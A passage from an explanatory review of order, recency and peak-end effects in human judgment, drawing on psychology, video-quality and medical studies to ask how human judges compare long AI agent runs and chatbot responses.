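Their other two experiments measured automatic preference by how quickly people paired each option with words such as "better" and "worse". In one, 123 people learned about pairs of salespeople and pairs of teams, spending 30 seconds on each option. They paired the first option more readily with "better", but when asked directly they showed no preference for it. In the other, 31 people saw photographs of two convicted criminals. They paired the first one more readily with "better for parole", and their direct answers again showed no significant effect.

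Carney and Banaji used the experiment with criminals to test whether coming first simply makes an option seem more extreme. If it did, the first criminal should have seemed worse. People favored the first criminal instead, which Carney and Banaji take as evidence of a general advantage for whatever comes first. But the result fits Koh's pattern equally well, because giving more weight to the second option also favors the first of two unattractive ones. The results for gum and salespeople are harder to reconcile with that pattern, because people presumably found them at least mildly attractive.

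Hu, Domenech and Pessiglione (2020) found in *Order matters* that people were more likely to choose items they saw early, even when they took as long as they liked. They recruited 92 people and analyzed the choices of 89. Participants first rated items such as snacks, films and music albums. They then viewed sets of three to six items, one item at a time, and chose a favorite from each set. Each item appeared at a random place on the screen, so its place in the viewing order did not depend on its screen location.

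The researchers propose that people compare each new item with the best one so far, rather than waiting until the end, and that after each comparison the winner seems slightly more valuable and the loser slightly less. Suppose that three films are worth 70, 60 and 50 to someone, and that each comparison adds 2 points to the winner and takes 2 from the loser. If the films appear in that order, the best one wins twice and finishes at 74, while the runner-up drops to 58. If the best film comes last, it wins only once and finishes at 72, while the runner-up gains 2 points, then loses them, and finishes at 60. The best film's lead is 16 points in the first case and 12 in the second, and the smaller lead makes the person more likely to choose the wrong film.

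The choices matched this prediction. When items stayed hidden after their turn, people were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose their highest-rated item for each place later that it appeared. A second group could uncover the items again one by one but did so in only 12% of trials, and the drop was 2 points per place. In these two groups, moving the highest-rated item from first to fifth would lower its chance of being chosen by six to eight points. A third group saw all the items together again before choosing, and the drop was 0.4 points per place, which was not significant. This suggests that seeing the items together again removes the effect, although the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

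With only two items, the basic version of this model predicts no order effect, because there is one comparison and the better item wins in either order. The best-fitting version also gives the first item a bonus when it appears, as if it had beaten an empty alternative. That bonus would favor the first of two items, but Hu and colleagues did not test pairs.

### Why the results differ

Attractiveness can explain reversals in the order effect within an experiment like Koh's, where people liked some pairs and disliked others, but it can't explain why an early position helped attractive snacks and films and not attractive jingles.

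One possible reason is that the items make different demands on memory. After hearing an unfamiliar jingle once, a listener has only a fading impression of it, and the reference level may fill in what is missing. Someone who sees the poster for a film they know can easily remember the film and their opinion of it, so little fades, and an early comparison may have a lasting effect on that opinion. None of these experiments varied how familiar the items were, so this explanation is a guess.

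The task may matter too. The bubble gum experiment measured a quick grab and the tests of salespeople and criminals measured reaction times, neither of which is much like a considered verdict. In the experiments with printed words, the sentence itself determined which item people compared with the other.

A judge comparing two agent runs may use both a verdict formed while watching the first run and a fading memory of its details. The verdict could protect the first run's rating, while the fading memory could pull that rating toward the judge's usual standard. These experiments therefore don't reliably predict whether order will favor the first or second of two long outputs.

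### Position in large datasets of chatbot answers

NVIDIA researchers have published figures on the effect of position in two large collections of human preferences between model outputs. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the first. Annotators saw a prompt and two written responses, rated each response separately, then said which was better and by how much. The scale ran from −3 for Response 1 to 3 for Response 2, and annotators could not call the responses equally good. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts and rounded the result. The rounded average was zero for 22% of the tasks.

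Response 2 won 41.6% of the tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%. Among tasks where one response won, Response 2 won 53%. In the Bradley–Terry model, this is a lead of 0.13 in log-odds, or 23 Elo points, for a response that differs from the other only in position. The dataset has about 9,100 tasks, so a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance. Most of the gap, 3.7 of the 5.1 percentage points, came from close calls. Annotators rated Response 2 "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 "slightly better" in 14.8%.

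This may not be an order effect. Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, though they also suggest that the later response could have made a stronger impression. The separate helpfulness ratings are similarly lopsided, with Response 2 scoring higher in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%. One would expect this if the second responses were better, but the same annotators rated both responses before comparing them, so order could have affected the ratings too. To tell the explanations apart, the researchers would have to show the same pairs in the opposite order.

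Slot bias is also possible, because annotators can read and reread two short texts in any order and may not always read "Response 2" last. The wording of the scale is less of a concern, because its options run from "Response 1 is much better than Response 2" to "Response 2 is much better than Response 1", so each response is the subject of the options that favor it.

In the second, much larger collection, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 40,476 samples from 17 models, with an average preference of −0.003 on the same scale. They describe the position bias as low because the average is small compared with the standard deviation of 1.95. That comparison shows that position explains little of the variation between samples. Testing whether position matters on average requires comparing the average with its standard error instead.

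| Type of task | Samples | Average preference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 0.023 | 0.029 |
| Code | 8,857 | −0.128 | 0.020 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.042 | 0.019 |

The standard errors are calculated from the published standard deviations. For code, the average is more than six standard errors below zero, so annotators favored Response 1. This preference is about twice as large as the one for Response 2 in the earlier collection, where the average was 0.065. The other three groups lean slightly toward Response 2 and together almost exactly cancel out the result for code, so the overall figure is not good evidence that position made no difference.

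This result is also not evidence that code reviewers prefer what they read first. Wang and colleagues again mention that the models may have been unevenly distributed between the two positions. Unlike the other groups, the code group had annotators who had worked in software engineering, and its responses were the longest.

Neither collection tests Koh's pattern, because both averages combine good and bad pairs. If annotators favored the second of two good answers and the first of two bad ones, the average order effect could be zero in a balanced dataset. As a rough check, researchers could use the helpfulness ratings in the first collection to compare how often Response 2 won when both responses were rated high with how often it won when both were rated low.

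The responses are also short, averaging about 1,500 characters in the first collection and 1,700 in the second, so each takes a minute or two to read. A reader who forgets something can immediately look back.

### The same answers in both orders

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) showed 75 crowd workers the same pairs of answers in both orders, to compare the workers with the AI judges that are the main subject of *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. Each worker judged 15 pairs of answers to one question, such as whether basil can cause an overdose of vitamin D, and then the same 15 pairs with the answers swapped, in a single set of 30. Workers clicked to open answer A, then answer B, and had to choose one.

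Koo and colleagues counted a pair as biased if the worker chose the same position both times. Counting only the more common direction (first both times or second both times), this happened for 20% of pairs on average. They conclude that people are biased, though less than AI judges on average. However, someone who flipped a coin for every answer would choose the first position both times for 25% of pairs and the second both times for another 25%, so random inconsistency alone could produce the 20% figure.

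To find a lean toward one position, one needs the figures for both directions. If $a$ is the share of pairs for which workers chose the first position twice, and $b$ is the share for which they chose the second position twice, then the first position wins

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

of all the choices. For the remaining pairs, workers chose the same answer both times, so each position won once. Koo and colleagues give only the larger of the two shares. If the smaller one was also 20%, neither position had an advantage. If it was zero, the favored position won 60% of choices. The true figure could be anywhere between these limits, and the published figure for people doesn't reveal which position was favored.

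The design also can't separate the effect of opening an answer first from the effect of its being in slot A, because workers always opened answer A before answer B. Each worker saw every pair twice, so some may have recognized a pair and repeated their earlier choice, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

### Two studies of robots

Two small experiments with robots come closer to agent runs, because people watched or took part in a sequence of actions. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025), 14 people watched four recordings of each of two robot arms trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in the right place. The robots differed only in the face on the screen, and one face had larger eyes to make it look cuter. On average, participants gave the robot they saw first an overall rating of 3.86 out of 5 and the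 second 3.35.

The researchers mention this as a possible confounding factor but don't test whether it is significant. With 14 people and ratings that varied widely, a difference of half a point could easily be due to chance. A gripper also broke on the second day of the study, which lowered opinions of the robot.

The cuteness ratings suggest a different kind of order effect. The cute robot averaged 3.71 when people saw it first and 4.29 when they saw it second, whereas the plain robot averaged 3.14 when seen first and 2.43 when seen second. The gap between the robots was therefore 0.57 points among ratings of the first robot seen and 1.86 among ratings of the second. Eggers and colleagues suspect that people used the first robot as a baseline for the second. This is a *contrast effect*, in which the second item seems more different from the first than it would by itself, so its rating can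 rise or fall depending on what came before. Participants rated each robot separately on the same form, so slot bias is unlikely to explain either result.

Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Robots Intervene?*, had 32 people prepare a patient's tray in a mock hospital storeroom, once with a robot that followed them and prompted them often, and once with a robot that mostly waited until they needed help. The order was random, and sessions averaged five to six minutes. Afterward, 13 people preferred the robot they met first, 16 preferred the one they met second, and 3 had no preference. The researchers call the effect of order negligible.

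The results are consistent with no order effect, but also with a substantial one. Among the 29 people with a preference, 55% chose the second robot, with a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 73%. An experiment would need about 1,800 judgments to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a preference as small as the 53% in NVIDIA's first collection. The people in the storeroom were also doing the task themselves, which probably makes a session easier to remember than a recording.

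The next table puts the choices between two options on a common scale. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, except those for Koo and colleagues, which are the limits calculated above.

| Choice | Share for the second option | Range | Could slot bias explain a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gum, within about a second (Carney and Banaji) | 38% | 29–47% | No, the sides were balanced |
| Gum, with time to think (Carney and Banaji) | 49% | 39–59% | No, the sides were balanced |
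| Chatbot responses, 2024 collection (Wang and colleagues) | 53% | 52–54% | Yes, and so could unequal quality |
| Short answers in both orders (Koo and colleagues) | unknown | 40–60% | Yes, A always opened first |
| Robots met in person (Hriscu and colleagues) | 55% | 37–73% | Unlikely, the sessions were separate |

The only precise estimate comes from the study with the most serious confound. The robot sessions are the longest, but they give the least precise estimate.

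### Long videos and agent runs

A brief search found no experiments that showed people long videos or agent runs in both orders and reported how their choices changed. Several recent studies control for position but do not measure an order effect.

*PADMÉ* (2026), which tests AI systems that evaluate agents, includes 1,000 pairs of agent runs and randomizes the order within each pair. The run that was supposed to be better appeared second in 51.1% of them. This shows that the randomization worked, but it doesn't measure which runs people chose. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* likewise assigned the labels A and B at random for its expert judges. *AgentLens* (2026) does swap the order of coding agents and compare the verdicts, but its judges are AI models.

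For video, *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (2026) describes a test for annotators who significantly favor the left or right side. The researchers discard all of their judgments. But annotators can play the two videos together, play them separately or replay them, so the side of the screen doesn't determine which video they watch first. An annotator who always favors the last video they watch could pass the test if they sometimes start on the left and sometimes on the right. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), annotators judged answers about long videos with the help of selected moments. They chose the two slots almost equally often, but we can likewise infer little from this about the order in which people watch.

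Researchers may not need a new experiment to measure the effect. If they already play one recording after the other in random order and log the order, they can calculate how often judges chose the second. Reporting this rate separately for good and bad pairs would also show whether Koh's pattern holds for recordings much longer than a minute.

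## Which moments of a long sequence decide how the whole is judged?

Position also matters within a single recording. Television engineers ran into this in the 1990s, because the quality of digitally coded pictures changes from moment to moment. In MPEG-2, the system they were testing, scenes with a lot of motion could overflow a buffer and distort the picture, so ten good seconds might come just before ten bad ones. The standard test used 10-second clips, usually with a single level of quality. Aldridge, Davidoff and colleagues pointed out in *Recency effect in the subjective assessment of digitally-coded television pictures* (1995) that this test could not easily deal with such changes.

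In *Measurement of scene-dependent quality variations in digitally coded television pictures* (1995), Aldridge and colleagues showed people 30-second clips and found that viewers gave more weight to distortion near the end. Ratings on a five-point scale were typically about half a point lower when the same distortion came in the last 10 seconds instead of the first 10. That is half the distance between "good" and "fair" as such scales are usually labelled. The extra influence of what came last is called *recency*, and they think it probably reflects the short span of working memory.

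An order effect between clips is an unlikely explanation, because the test presents clips in pairs and randomizes which one comes first (Mercer Moss, Wang and colleagues, 2016, *On the Optimal Presentation Duration for Subjective Video Quality Assessment*).

*Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality* (Hands and Avons, 2001) reports five experiments. People gave a 30-second video a lower rating when its worst part came at the end rather than the beginning. How long a distortion lasted had little effect. The best predictor of the rating was how bad the picture got at its worst.

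### Recency and severity in one formula

Hamberg and de Ridder (1999), in *Time-varying Image Quality*, built a model that predicts viewers' overall ratings of a video from the ratings they give continuously as it plays. The model gives less weight to older moments and more to severe distortion. Viewers rated a three-minute video continuously, and also gave overall ratings to segments of 10, 30, 60 and 180 seconds from the same material.

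One way to write such a model is

$$U = \left(\frac{\int_0^T e^{-(T-t)/26}\,u(t)^3\,dt}{\int_0^T e^{-(T-t)/26}\,dt}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Here $u(t)$ is how far the picture falls short of perfect at time $t$, $T$ is the length of the clip in seconds, and $U$ is how far the whole clip seems to fall short. The 26 seconds and the power of 3 fitted Hamberg and de Ridder's data best.

The exponential weighting produces the recency effect. A moment's weight halves for every 18 seconds it falls before the end, so a moment 60 seconds before the end has a weight of $e^{-60/26}$, or about 10% of the final moment's weight.

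The power of 3 makes the worst moments count more. Suppose every moment has the same weight, so that recency has no effect. One clip is 1 point short of perfect throughout, and another is 3 points short for a third of the time and otherwise perfect. Both average 1 point short, but the formula gives the second clip $(27/3)^{1/3}$, or about 2.1, so it should seem about twice as bad as the first.

The formula can also produce a difference like the one that Aldridge and colleagues measured. In a 30-second clip, the last 10 seconds have 2.2 times the weight of the first 10. If the picture is 3 points short of perfect for 10 seconds and perfect for the other 20, the clip as a whole seems 1.8 points short when the bad part comes first and 2.3 points short when it comes last. That is a difference of half a point. (The 3 points are an assumption, and milder distortion would give a smaller difference.)

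### Why the formula fails for a forty-minute recording

In a forty-minute recording, the formula would give 99% of the weight to the last two minutes. In run X, the expense-claim example from the first section, the agent misses the email at minute 14, which is 26 minutes before the end, so that moment has a weight of $e^{-60}$, or about $10^{-26}$. Even with severity raised to the power of 3, the missed email would have to be almost 500 million times as severe as a flaw in the final second to affect the verdict equally. People don't judge work this way. Someone who saw an agent delete a customer's files at minute 14 would still hold it against the agent at minute 40.

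The rate of fading may depend on the length of the recording. If 26 seconds is the right constant for three minutes and it scales in proportion, the constant for forty minutes is 5.8 minutes. The missed email would then have a weight of about 1%, and it would need to be only 4.5 times as severe as the final flaw to count equally. Hamberg and de Ridder fitted a single constant to segments of very different lengths, which is some evidence against scaling for clips of up to three minutes. Their data don't cover longer recordings, and in the forty-minute example the severity required with a fixed constant is 100 million times that required with a scaled one.

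Unlike a mistake in office work, a distorted picture has no further consequences for the viewer once it clears up. A missed email makes the final claim wrong, so a judge who checks the amount at minute 39 may be reminded of the mistake at minute 14. But a judge can watch an agent miss an email without noticing anything wrong, whereas distortion is visible when it happens.

People may also judge long videos by a different standard from short ones. Mercer Moss and colleagues describe an experiment in which viewers gave higher quality ratings to clips of 60, 120 and 240 seconds than to clips of 10, 15 and 30 seconds. The experimenters suggested that viewers of longer clips pay more attention to the content and become less critical of the picture. A judge absorbed in an agent's task might likewise overlook clumsy steps, although the experiment involved only picture quality.

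### The streaming standard

Streaming companies need a single score for a whole viewing session. P.1203, an international standard from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), estimates one. The standard first scores the sound and the picture for every second. The latest version of its final part, P.1203.3 (ITU, 2021), combines these scores into an estimate of audiovisual quality. It then accounts for the initial loading time and any stalls, when playback stops while more video loads, to estimate how good the session will seem afterward. ITU calls the result integral quality. The model covers sessions of 30 seconds to 5 minutes.

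The calculation includes measures of stalling and of changes in quality, and it uses 20 decision trees (branching sets of rules), so it is much more complicated than a fading average. An amendment adjusts the score when the sound is very bad or a stall is long. According to the Audiovisual Technology Group's *P.1203*, the developers trained and tested the model on more than a thousand video sequences that people had rated.

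The model's complexity makes its weighting hard to interpret. Seufert, Wehner and Casas could not easily identify its assumptions from its definition, so they varied the loading delay, stalls and quality changes in a working version and compared its scores with the results of earlier studies. The standard is useful for predicting opinions of a short streaming session, but it covers sessions of at most five minutes, and an agent run can last forty. The judge of an agent run is also not supposed to assess picture quality.

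### The peak-end rule

Psychologists who studied pain and pleasure found a similar pattern. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, compared two ways in which people might judge a past episode. They might add up how they felt throughout, as if replaying a film in memory. Or they might average a few remembered moments, as if looking at snapshots. According to the peak-end rule, the snapshots that matter most are the most intense moment and the last one. In its simplest form, the remembered intensity $R$ is

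$$R = \frac{P + E}{2},$$

where $P$ is the intensity at the peak and $E$ is the intensity at the end. The formula has no term for how long the episode lasted. When duration has little or no effect of its own on such judgments, psychologists call this *duration neglect*.

Varey and Kahneman tested the idea by showing people lists of discomfort ratings, supposedly recorded every five minutes by someone in an unpleasant situation. One list was 2, 5, 8. Another was 2, 5, 8, 4, which is the same episode with five more minutes of discomfort. The formula averages the peak and final ratings, so the shorter episode scores 8 and the longer one 6. People also judged the longer episode less unpleasant. Across all the lists, the peak and the end together explained 94% of the variation in people's judgments, and duration explained only another 3%.

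A list of three or four numbers is easy to keep in mind, so forgetting is a poor explanation for this result. People seem to judge the whole by a few moments even when they have all the information. A judge who can reread every step of a transcript might therefore still give most of the weight to its worst and last steps.

Fredrickson and Kahneman showed 32 students pleasant film clips, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and unpleasant ones, such as a medical film of an amputation. Each clip had little plot and came in a short version of about half a minute and a long version about three times as long. The students used a sliding knob to report their feelings as they watched, then rated the whole clip. Duration had no detectable effect on these ratings once the researchers accounted for feelings at the peak and the end. Students rated the long version of a puppy film slightly lower than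 the short one. By the end of the long version, their average response had fallen just below neutral.

### Choosing more pain

The cold-water experiment is closer to pairwise comparison, because people chose between two episodes they had been through. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 men held one hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the temperature rose by about one degree. The water was still unpleasant, but less so. The trials were about seven minutes apart, and half of the men had the long one first. After both trials, each man had to choose which one to repeat.

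Of the 32 men, 22 chose the long trial, although the short one would have minimized their pain. At 60 seconds, when the short trial ended, discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14 averaged 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. It then fell by 2.65 points during the long trial's extra 30 seconds. If discomfort peaked at 60 seconds, the peak-end formula gives about 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one.

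The men's individual responses also fit this explanation. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the 11 who felt little or no improvement.

Most of the men knew that the long trial had lasted longer, but their judgments of which trial was longer had a correlation of only 0.16 with their choice. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the men remembered the duration but didn't use it. So telling judges how long each agent took would not by itself make them take it into account.

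Whether the long trial came first or second had no detectable effect on the choice, although a group of 32 would reveal only a large effect. The size of the preference is also uncertain, since 22 of the 32 people (69%) chose the long trial, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 82%. In a repetition without the continuous discomfort ratings, 24 of 37 people chose it. Across both groups, the figure is 67%, with an interval of about 55% to 77%.

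People's mistake is also unusually easy to identify in this experiment, because the long trial contained the whole of the short one plus more pain, and nothing in the men's comments suggested that the extra pain had any benefit. Mistakes are seldom so clear when people compare agent runs. If one of two agents spends five more minutes checking its figures, those minutes might be a waste of time or the best part of the run.

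### Episodes as long as an agent run

Redelmeier and Kahneman studied much longer episodes, colonoscopies that lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. Patients reported their pain every minute and later judged the total pain. Their judgments correlated strongly with the pain at its worst moment and during the last three minutes, but they did not seem to remember longer procedures as particularly bad.

The doctor and nurse also judged each patient's overall discomfort, without seeing the patient's ratings. According to Kahneman and colleagues, these judgments too depended mainly on the worst and final moments and were unrelated to duration. This may be the most useful of the older findings for judging agent runs, because the doctor and nurse were observing someone else for up to an hour. But it is a correlation, and pain that is bad at the end of a procedure may also have been bad earlier.

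In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal colonoscopy or one with a modified ending. In the modified version, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. Staff opened the envelope with each patient's assignment only at the final stage of the procedure, so they couldn't treat the two groups differently before then.

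| Average for each group | Normal ending | Gentler ending |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the first three minutes (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Pain at its worst (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Patients who later had another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

Patients with the gentler ending remembered less discomfort, by 0.5 points, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). Average pain differed by only 0.2 points, which suggests that memory did not simply reflect the average. The average of peak and final pain differed by 0.45 points, much closer to the difference in remembered discomfort. This comparison is rough because patients reported pain and remembered discomfort on different scales.

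But the effect is modest. Half a point is only about a fifth of a standard deviation in patients' remembered discomfort. The difference in return rates was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical histories and test results.

### Is the rule better than a plain average?

In the same trial, average pain predicted remembered discomfort better than either the worst pain or the pain at the end, which is a problem for the peak-end rule. Redelmeier and colleagues found that the correlation with remembered discomfort was 0.56 for average pain, 0.44 for the worst pain, 0.40 for pain in the middle, 0.33 for pain in the last three minutes and 0.32 for pain in the first three.

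In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (2022), Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues combined 174 results from many kinds of experience. The peak and end correlated strongly with later judgments (0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), while duration had essentially no correlation with them. The peak and end predicted judgments better than the beginning, the least intense moment or the overall trend did, but no better than a plain average of the whole experience.

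The moments of an ordinary experience tend to resemble one another, which makes it hard to show that people ignore most of an episode when they judge it. An agent run that is good throughout has a good average, a good best moment and a good ending, so each of these will predict the rating. For the unpleasant films in Fredrickson and Kahneman's study, feelings at the peak and at the end had a correlation of 0.91. Once the researchers controlled for the peak, feelings at the end added almost nothing to the prediction of ratings for these films, and only a little for the pleasant ones.

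The most convincing evidence therefore comes from experiments that change only the ending, such as the cold-water and colonoscopy trials. Even these don't prove that the last moment gets extra weight simply for being last. Some later experiments reproduced such results, but researchers attributed them to other processes. Adding a mild ending also lowers the average intensity, for instance, so someone who weighted every moment equally would still prefer the longer cold-water trial. The television experiments avoid this problem because moving the same distortion from the beginning to the end leaves the average unchanged.

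Sometimes the ending matters because of its meaning. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier experiment in which people got to know a stranger over three 30-minute conversations. Among people who thought they would not meet the stranger again after that day, feelings during the last conversation closely matched their judgment of the relationship as a whole. The match disappeared among those who expected to meet again, although the last conversation was just as recent.

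In an agent run, the final screen is both the most recent one and the one that shows the result, so its influence on judges could come from either. To find out which matters, researchers could show judges the same run with different amounts of uneventful footage after the submission. The submission should lose influence as the footage gets longer if recency matters, but the extra footage should have little effect if the submission itself matters.

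People also neglect duration when they judge whole lives. *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* reports three studies in which participants rated descriptions of other people's lives. They rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly higher than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. They also rated a terrible life higher when some moderately bad years were added. They seemed to average the years more than add them up. By the same logic, an agent that finishes its task and then spends ten minutes on harmless but mediocre extra work might receive a lower rating than one that stops when the task is done.

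Back (2025) reports that in people's judgments of their own well-being, the influence of peaks and endings depended on whether the question was general or more specific, and on whether the researchers defined a peak or an ending as a moment, a day or a week. A forty-minute agent run also has no obvious unit. Its "end" could be the last click, the last screen or everything after the agent filled in the form, and the peak-end rule makes different predictions for each.

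The peak is even harder to define for agent runs, because a judge can miss the worst moment. A patient doesn't overlook the worst pain of a colonoscopy, but the worst moment in run X is an email that the agent never opens. A judge who doesn't notice this will remember some smaller flaw as the low point, and the peak-end rule then predicts that the judge will prefer X, which looks smooth and ends neatly. If the judge does notice the missed email, the peak counts against X and the ending counts in its favor. Duration neglect might help run Y, because ten minutes of fumbling with a form would count little more than one minute.

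### When the beginning has more influence

*Primacy* is the extra influence of what came first. Hands and Avons interpreted their results with the belief-adjustment model of Hogarth and Einhorn, in which people form an opinion and revise it as new evidence arrives. A simple version of this idea can produce both primacy and recency. After moment $k$, the opinion $J_k$ is

$$J_k = J_{k-1} + a_k(x_k - J_{k-1}),$$

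where $x_k$ is the quality of that moment and $a_k$ is how far the judge moves toward it. The first moment sets the opinion, so $a_1$ is 100%. The next table shows how much each of three moments contributes to the final opinion.

| Size of each adjustment | First moment | Second moment | Third moment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 50%, 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | recency |
| 100%, 50%, 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | plain average |
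| 100%, 25%, 10% | 67.5% | 22.5% | 10% | primacy |

To weight every moment equally, a judge has to make smaller and smaller adjustments to their overall opinion as the evidence accumulates. If the adjustments stay the same size, later moments have more influence, because each adjustment also reduces the weight of everything before it. For example, a viewer who moved 3.8% of the way toward the current picture quality every second would produce the 26-second fading in Hamberg and de Ridder's model. If the adjustments shrink too quickly, the first moments dominate.

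A judge watching a forty-minute run may decide after five minutes that the agent is competent and barely revise that opinion later, or may keep revising it until the last screen. This difference resembles Hastie and Park's distinction between on-line and memory-based judgments, except that even an on-line judgment can favor early or late evidence.

In some television research, viewers seem to commit to a judgment early. Mercer Moss and colleagues cite an experiment by Pinson and Wolf, who compared ratings given during a video with ratings given at the end. The correlation rose above 0.9 after about six seconds. Viewers may have made up their minds by then, but if a clip's quality hardly changes, six seconds may be enough to judge it.

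*Study of Temporal Effects on Subjective Video Quality of Experience* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2017) found signs of both recency and primacy in longer videos. In the study, 56 people watched videos of at least a minute on a phone. The 112 videos were made by applying eight patterns of compression and stalling to 14 clips, and each person watched 88 of them over three sessions. Viewers moved a slider to rate their experience as they watched, then gave an overall rating on the same scale.

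Bampis and colleagues divided the continuous ratings into 10-second windows and checked how well each window predicted the overall rating. The last windows predicted it best. Going back from the end of the video, the correlation fell until about 45 seconds before the end, then rose again for earlier windows. When a video had stalled twice, even the last windows predicted the overall rating much less well. The researchers think that early unpleasant events had a lasting effect, so viewers relied on recent impressions mainly when the quality had been fairly stable.

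Their evidence for primacy is indirect. The impaired videos all simulated responses to the same drop in bandwidth, and the researchers did not compare an identical stall at the beginning and the end. A stall may have kept affecting people's judgments because it was severe rather than because it came early, which would make it another example of the peak effect. Kahneman and colleagues also suspected that initial moments dominate some memories, but did not test this in their experiments.

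### Does rating along the way remove recency?

Continuous rating removed the recency effect in Hands and Avons' experiments. When people rated the picture throughout the 30 seconds, it no longer mattered for the final rating whether the worst part came at the beginning or the end. Perhaps moving the slider drew their attention to the early distortion, or made them think of the final rating as a summary of their earlier ones.

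Continuous rating doesn't always help, though. In the cold-water experiment, the men reported their discomfort throughout, and 69% preferred the long trial. When the experiment was repeated without those reports, 65% of participants preferred it. The colonoscopy patients also reported their pain every minute, and the gentler ending still improved their memory of the procedure.

The results of Bampis and colleagues are harder to interpret. Their viewers rated continuously, yet the ratings from the last 10 seconds still predicted the overall rating best. But the slider was already near its final position when viewers gave the overall rating, which could have raised the correlation. The continuous ratings also fell faster during a stall than they recovered afterward, so the ratings in the last seconds partly reflected earlier problems. Hands and Avons tested recency better by moving the same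 flaw to different points in a video.

Bampis and colleagues also found that a plain average of the continuous ratings closely tracked people's overall ratings. When the two differ, the average may be more useful, because it weights every second equally and showed differences between patterns of stalling and compression that the overall ratings often did not. But equal weighting would also be a mistake for an agent run, since the agent in X takes only a few seconds to miss the email and spends most of the other forty minutes on routine work.

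## How does waiting change the influence of what came first?

The television viewers rated each video as soon as it ended. A reviewer of agent runs might read one transcript this week and the other next week, then take another week to decide. In 1959, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell tested delays like these using a trial transcript.

### One trial with four timetables

LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes an experiment in which Miller and Campbell edited the transcript of a trial where the plaintiff sought damages over a defective vaporizer. They put all the material supporting the plaintiff in one long block and all the material supporting the other side in another. Some people heard the two blocks back to back, and others heard them a week apart. Some then gave their opinion immediately, and others waited a week.

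| Gap between the two sides | Wait before the verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | No order effect |
| None | A week | The side heard first did better |
| A week | None | The side heard last did better |
| A week | A week | No order effect |

The second row shows a primacy effect and the third shows a recency effect, but here the terms apply to whole cases instead of moments within one video.

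### Two forgetting curves

Miller and Campbell reasoned that a case loses influence as people forget it, quickly at first and then more slowly. To see what follows, suppose that each case starts with an influence of 100. A part $L$ of this never fades, and the rest halves every week. After $t$ weeks the influence is

$$s(t) = L + (100 - L)\,2^{-t}.$$

If $L$ is 40, the influence is 100 at first, 70 after a week and 55 after two weeks. (These rates are only illustrative.)

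Now let $g$ be the gap between the two cases and $w$ the wait before the verdict, both in weeks. At the time of the verdict, the case heard last is $w$ weeks old and the case heard first is $g + w$ weeks old. The case heard last therefore leads by

$$s(w) - s(g+w) = (100 - L)\,2^{-w}\,(1 - 2^{-g}).$$

The factor $1 - 2^{-g}$ is zero when there is no gap and grows with the gap. The factor $2^{-w}$ halves the lead for every week of waiting. With a one-week gap, the lead is 100 − 70 = 30 if people decide immediately and 70 − 55 = 15 if they wait a week.

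The lead shrinks partly because both cases have lost influence, and that shared loss may not matter if people respond to the ratio of the two influences. If $L$ were zero, the case heard last would have twice the influence of the other however long people waited. With $L$ at 40, the ratio falls from 1.43 to 1.27. So the prediction that waiting makes the two influences more equal is safest if forgetting slows down with time, as it usually does.

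If both cases fade along identical curves, no gap or wait can make the later one's lead negative, so the curves can produce recency but never primacy. Primacy requires an extra assumption. Smith's *Primacy/Recency Effects* reports that the researchers assumed a message interferes with the processing of another that immediately follows it. But if interference simply made the later case weaker from the start, the first case should also have won when people decided immediately, and it didn't. The later case has to start out equally strong and then fade further.

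Suppose $L$ is 40 for the case heard first and 10 for the case heard last, and the influence of the last case falls from 100 to 55 in a week. The next table gives the influence of the first case, then that of the last.

| Gap | Wait | Both fade alike | The last case fades further |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| None | A week | 70, 70 | 70, 55 |
| A week | None | 70, 100 | 70, 100 |
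| A week | A week | 55, 70 | 55, 55 |

The right-hand column matches all four of Miller and Campbell's results, but this is weak support because 40 and 10 are values that happen to fit. It is also hard to see why a week-old case would interfere with a new one as much as a case people have just heard would. If the gap removes the interference, the bottom row goes back to 55 and 70, and the side heard last should still have a small lead, which an experiment could easily miss.

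### When memory and opinion disagree

Chester Insko varied both delays in a 1964 experiment, and the results supported the model. Other findings were less straightforward. Smith reports that memory alone did not strongly predict persuasion, which is a problem for an explanation based on forgetting.

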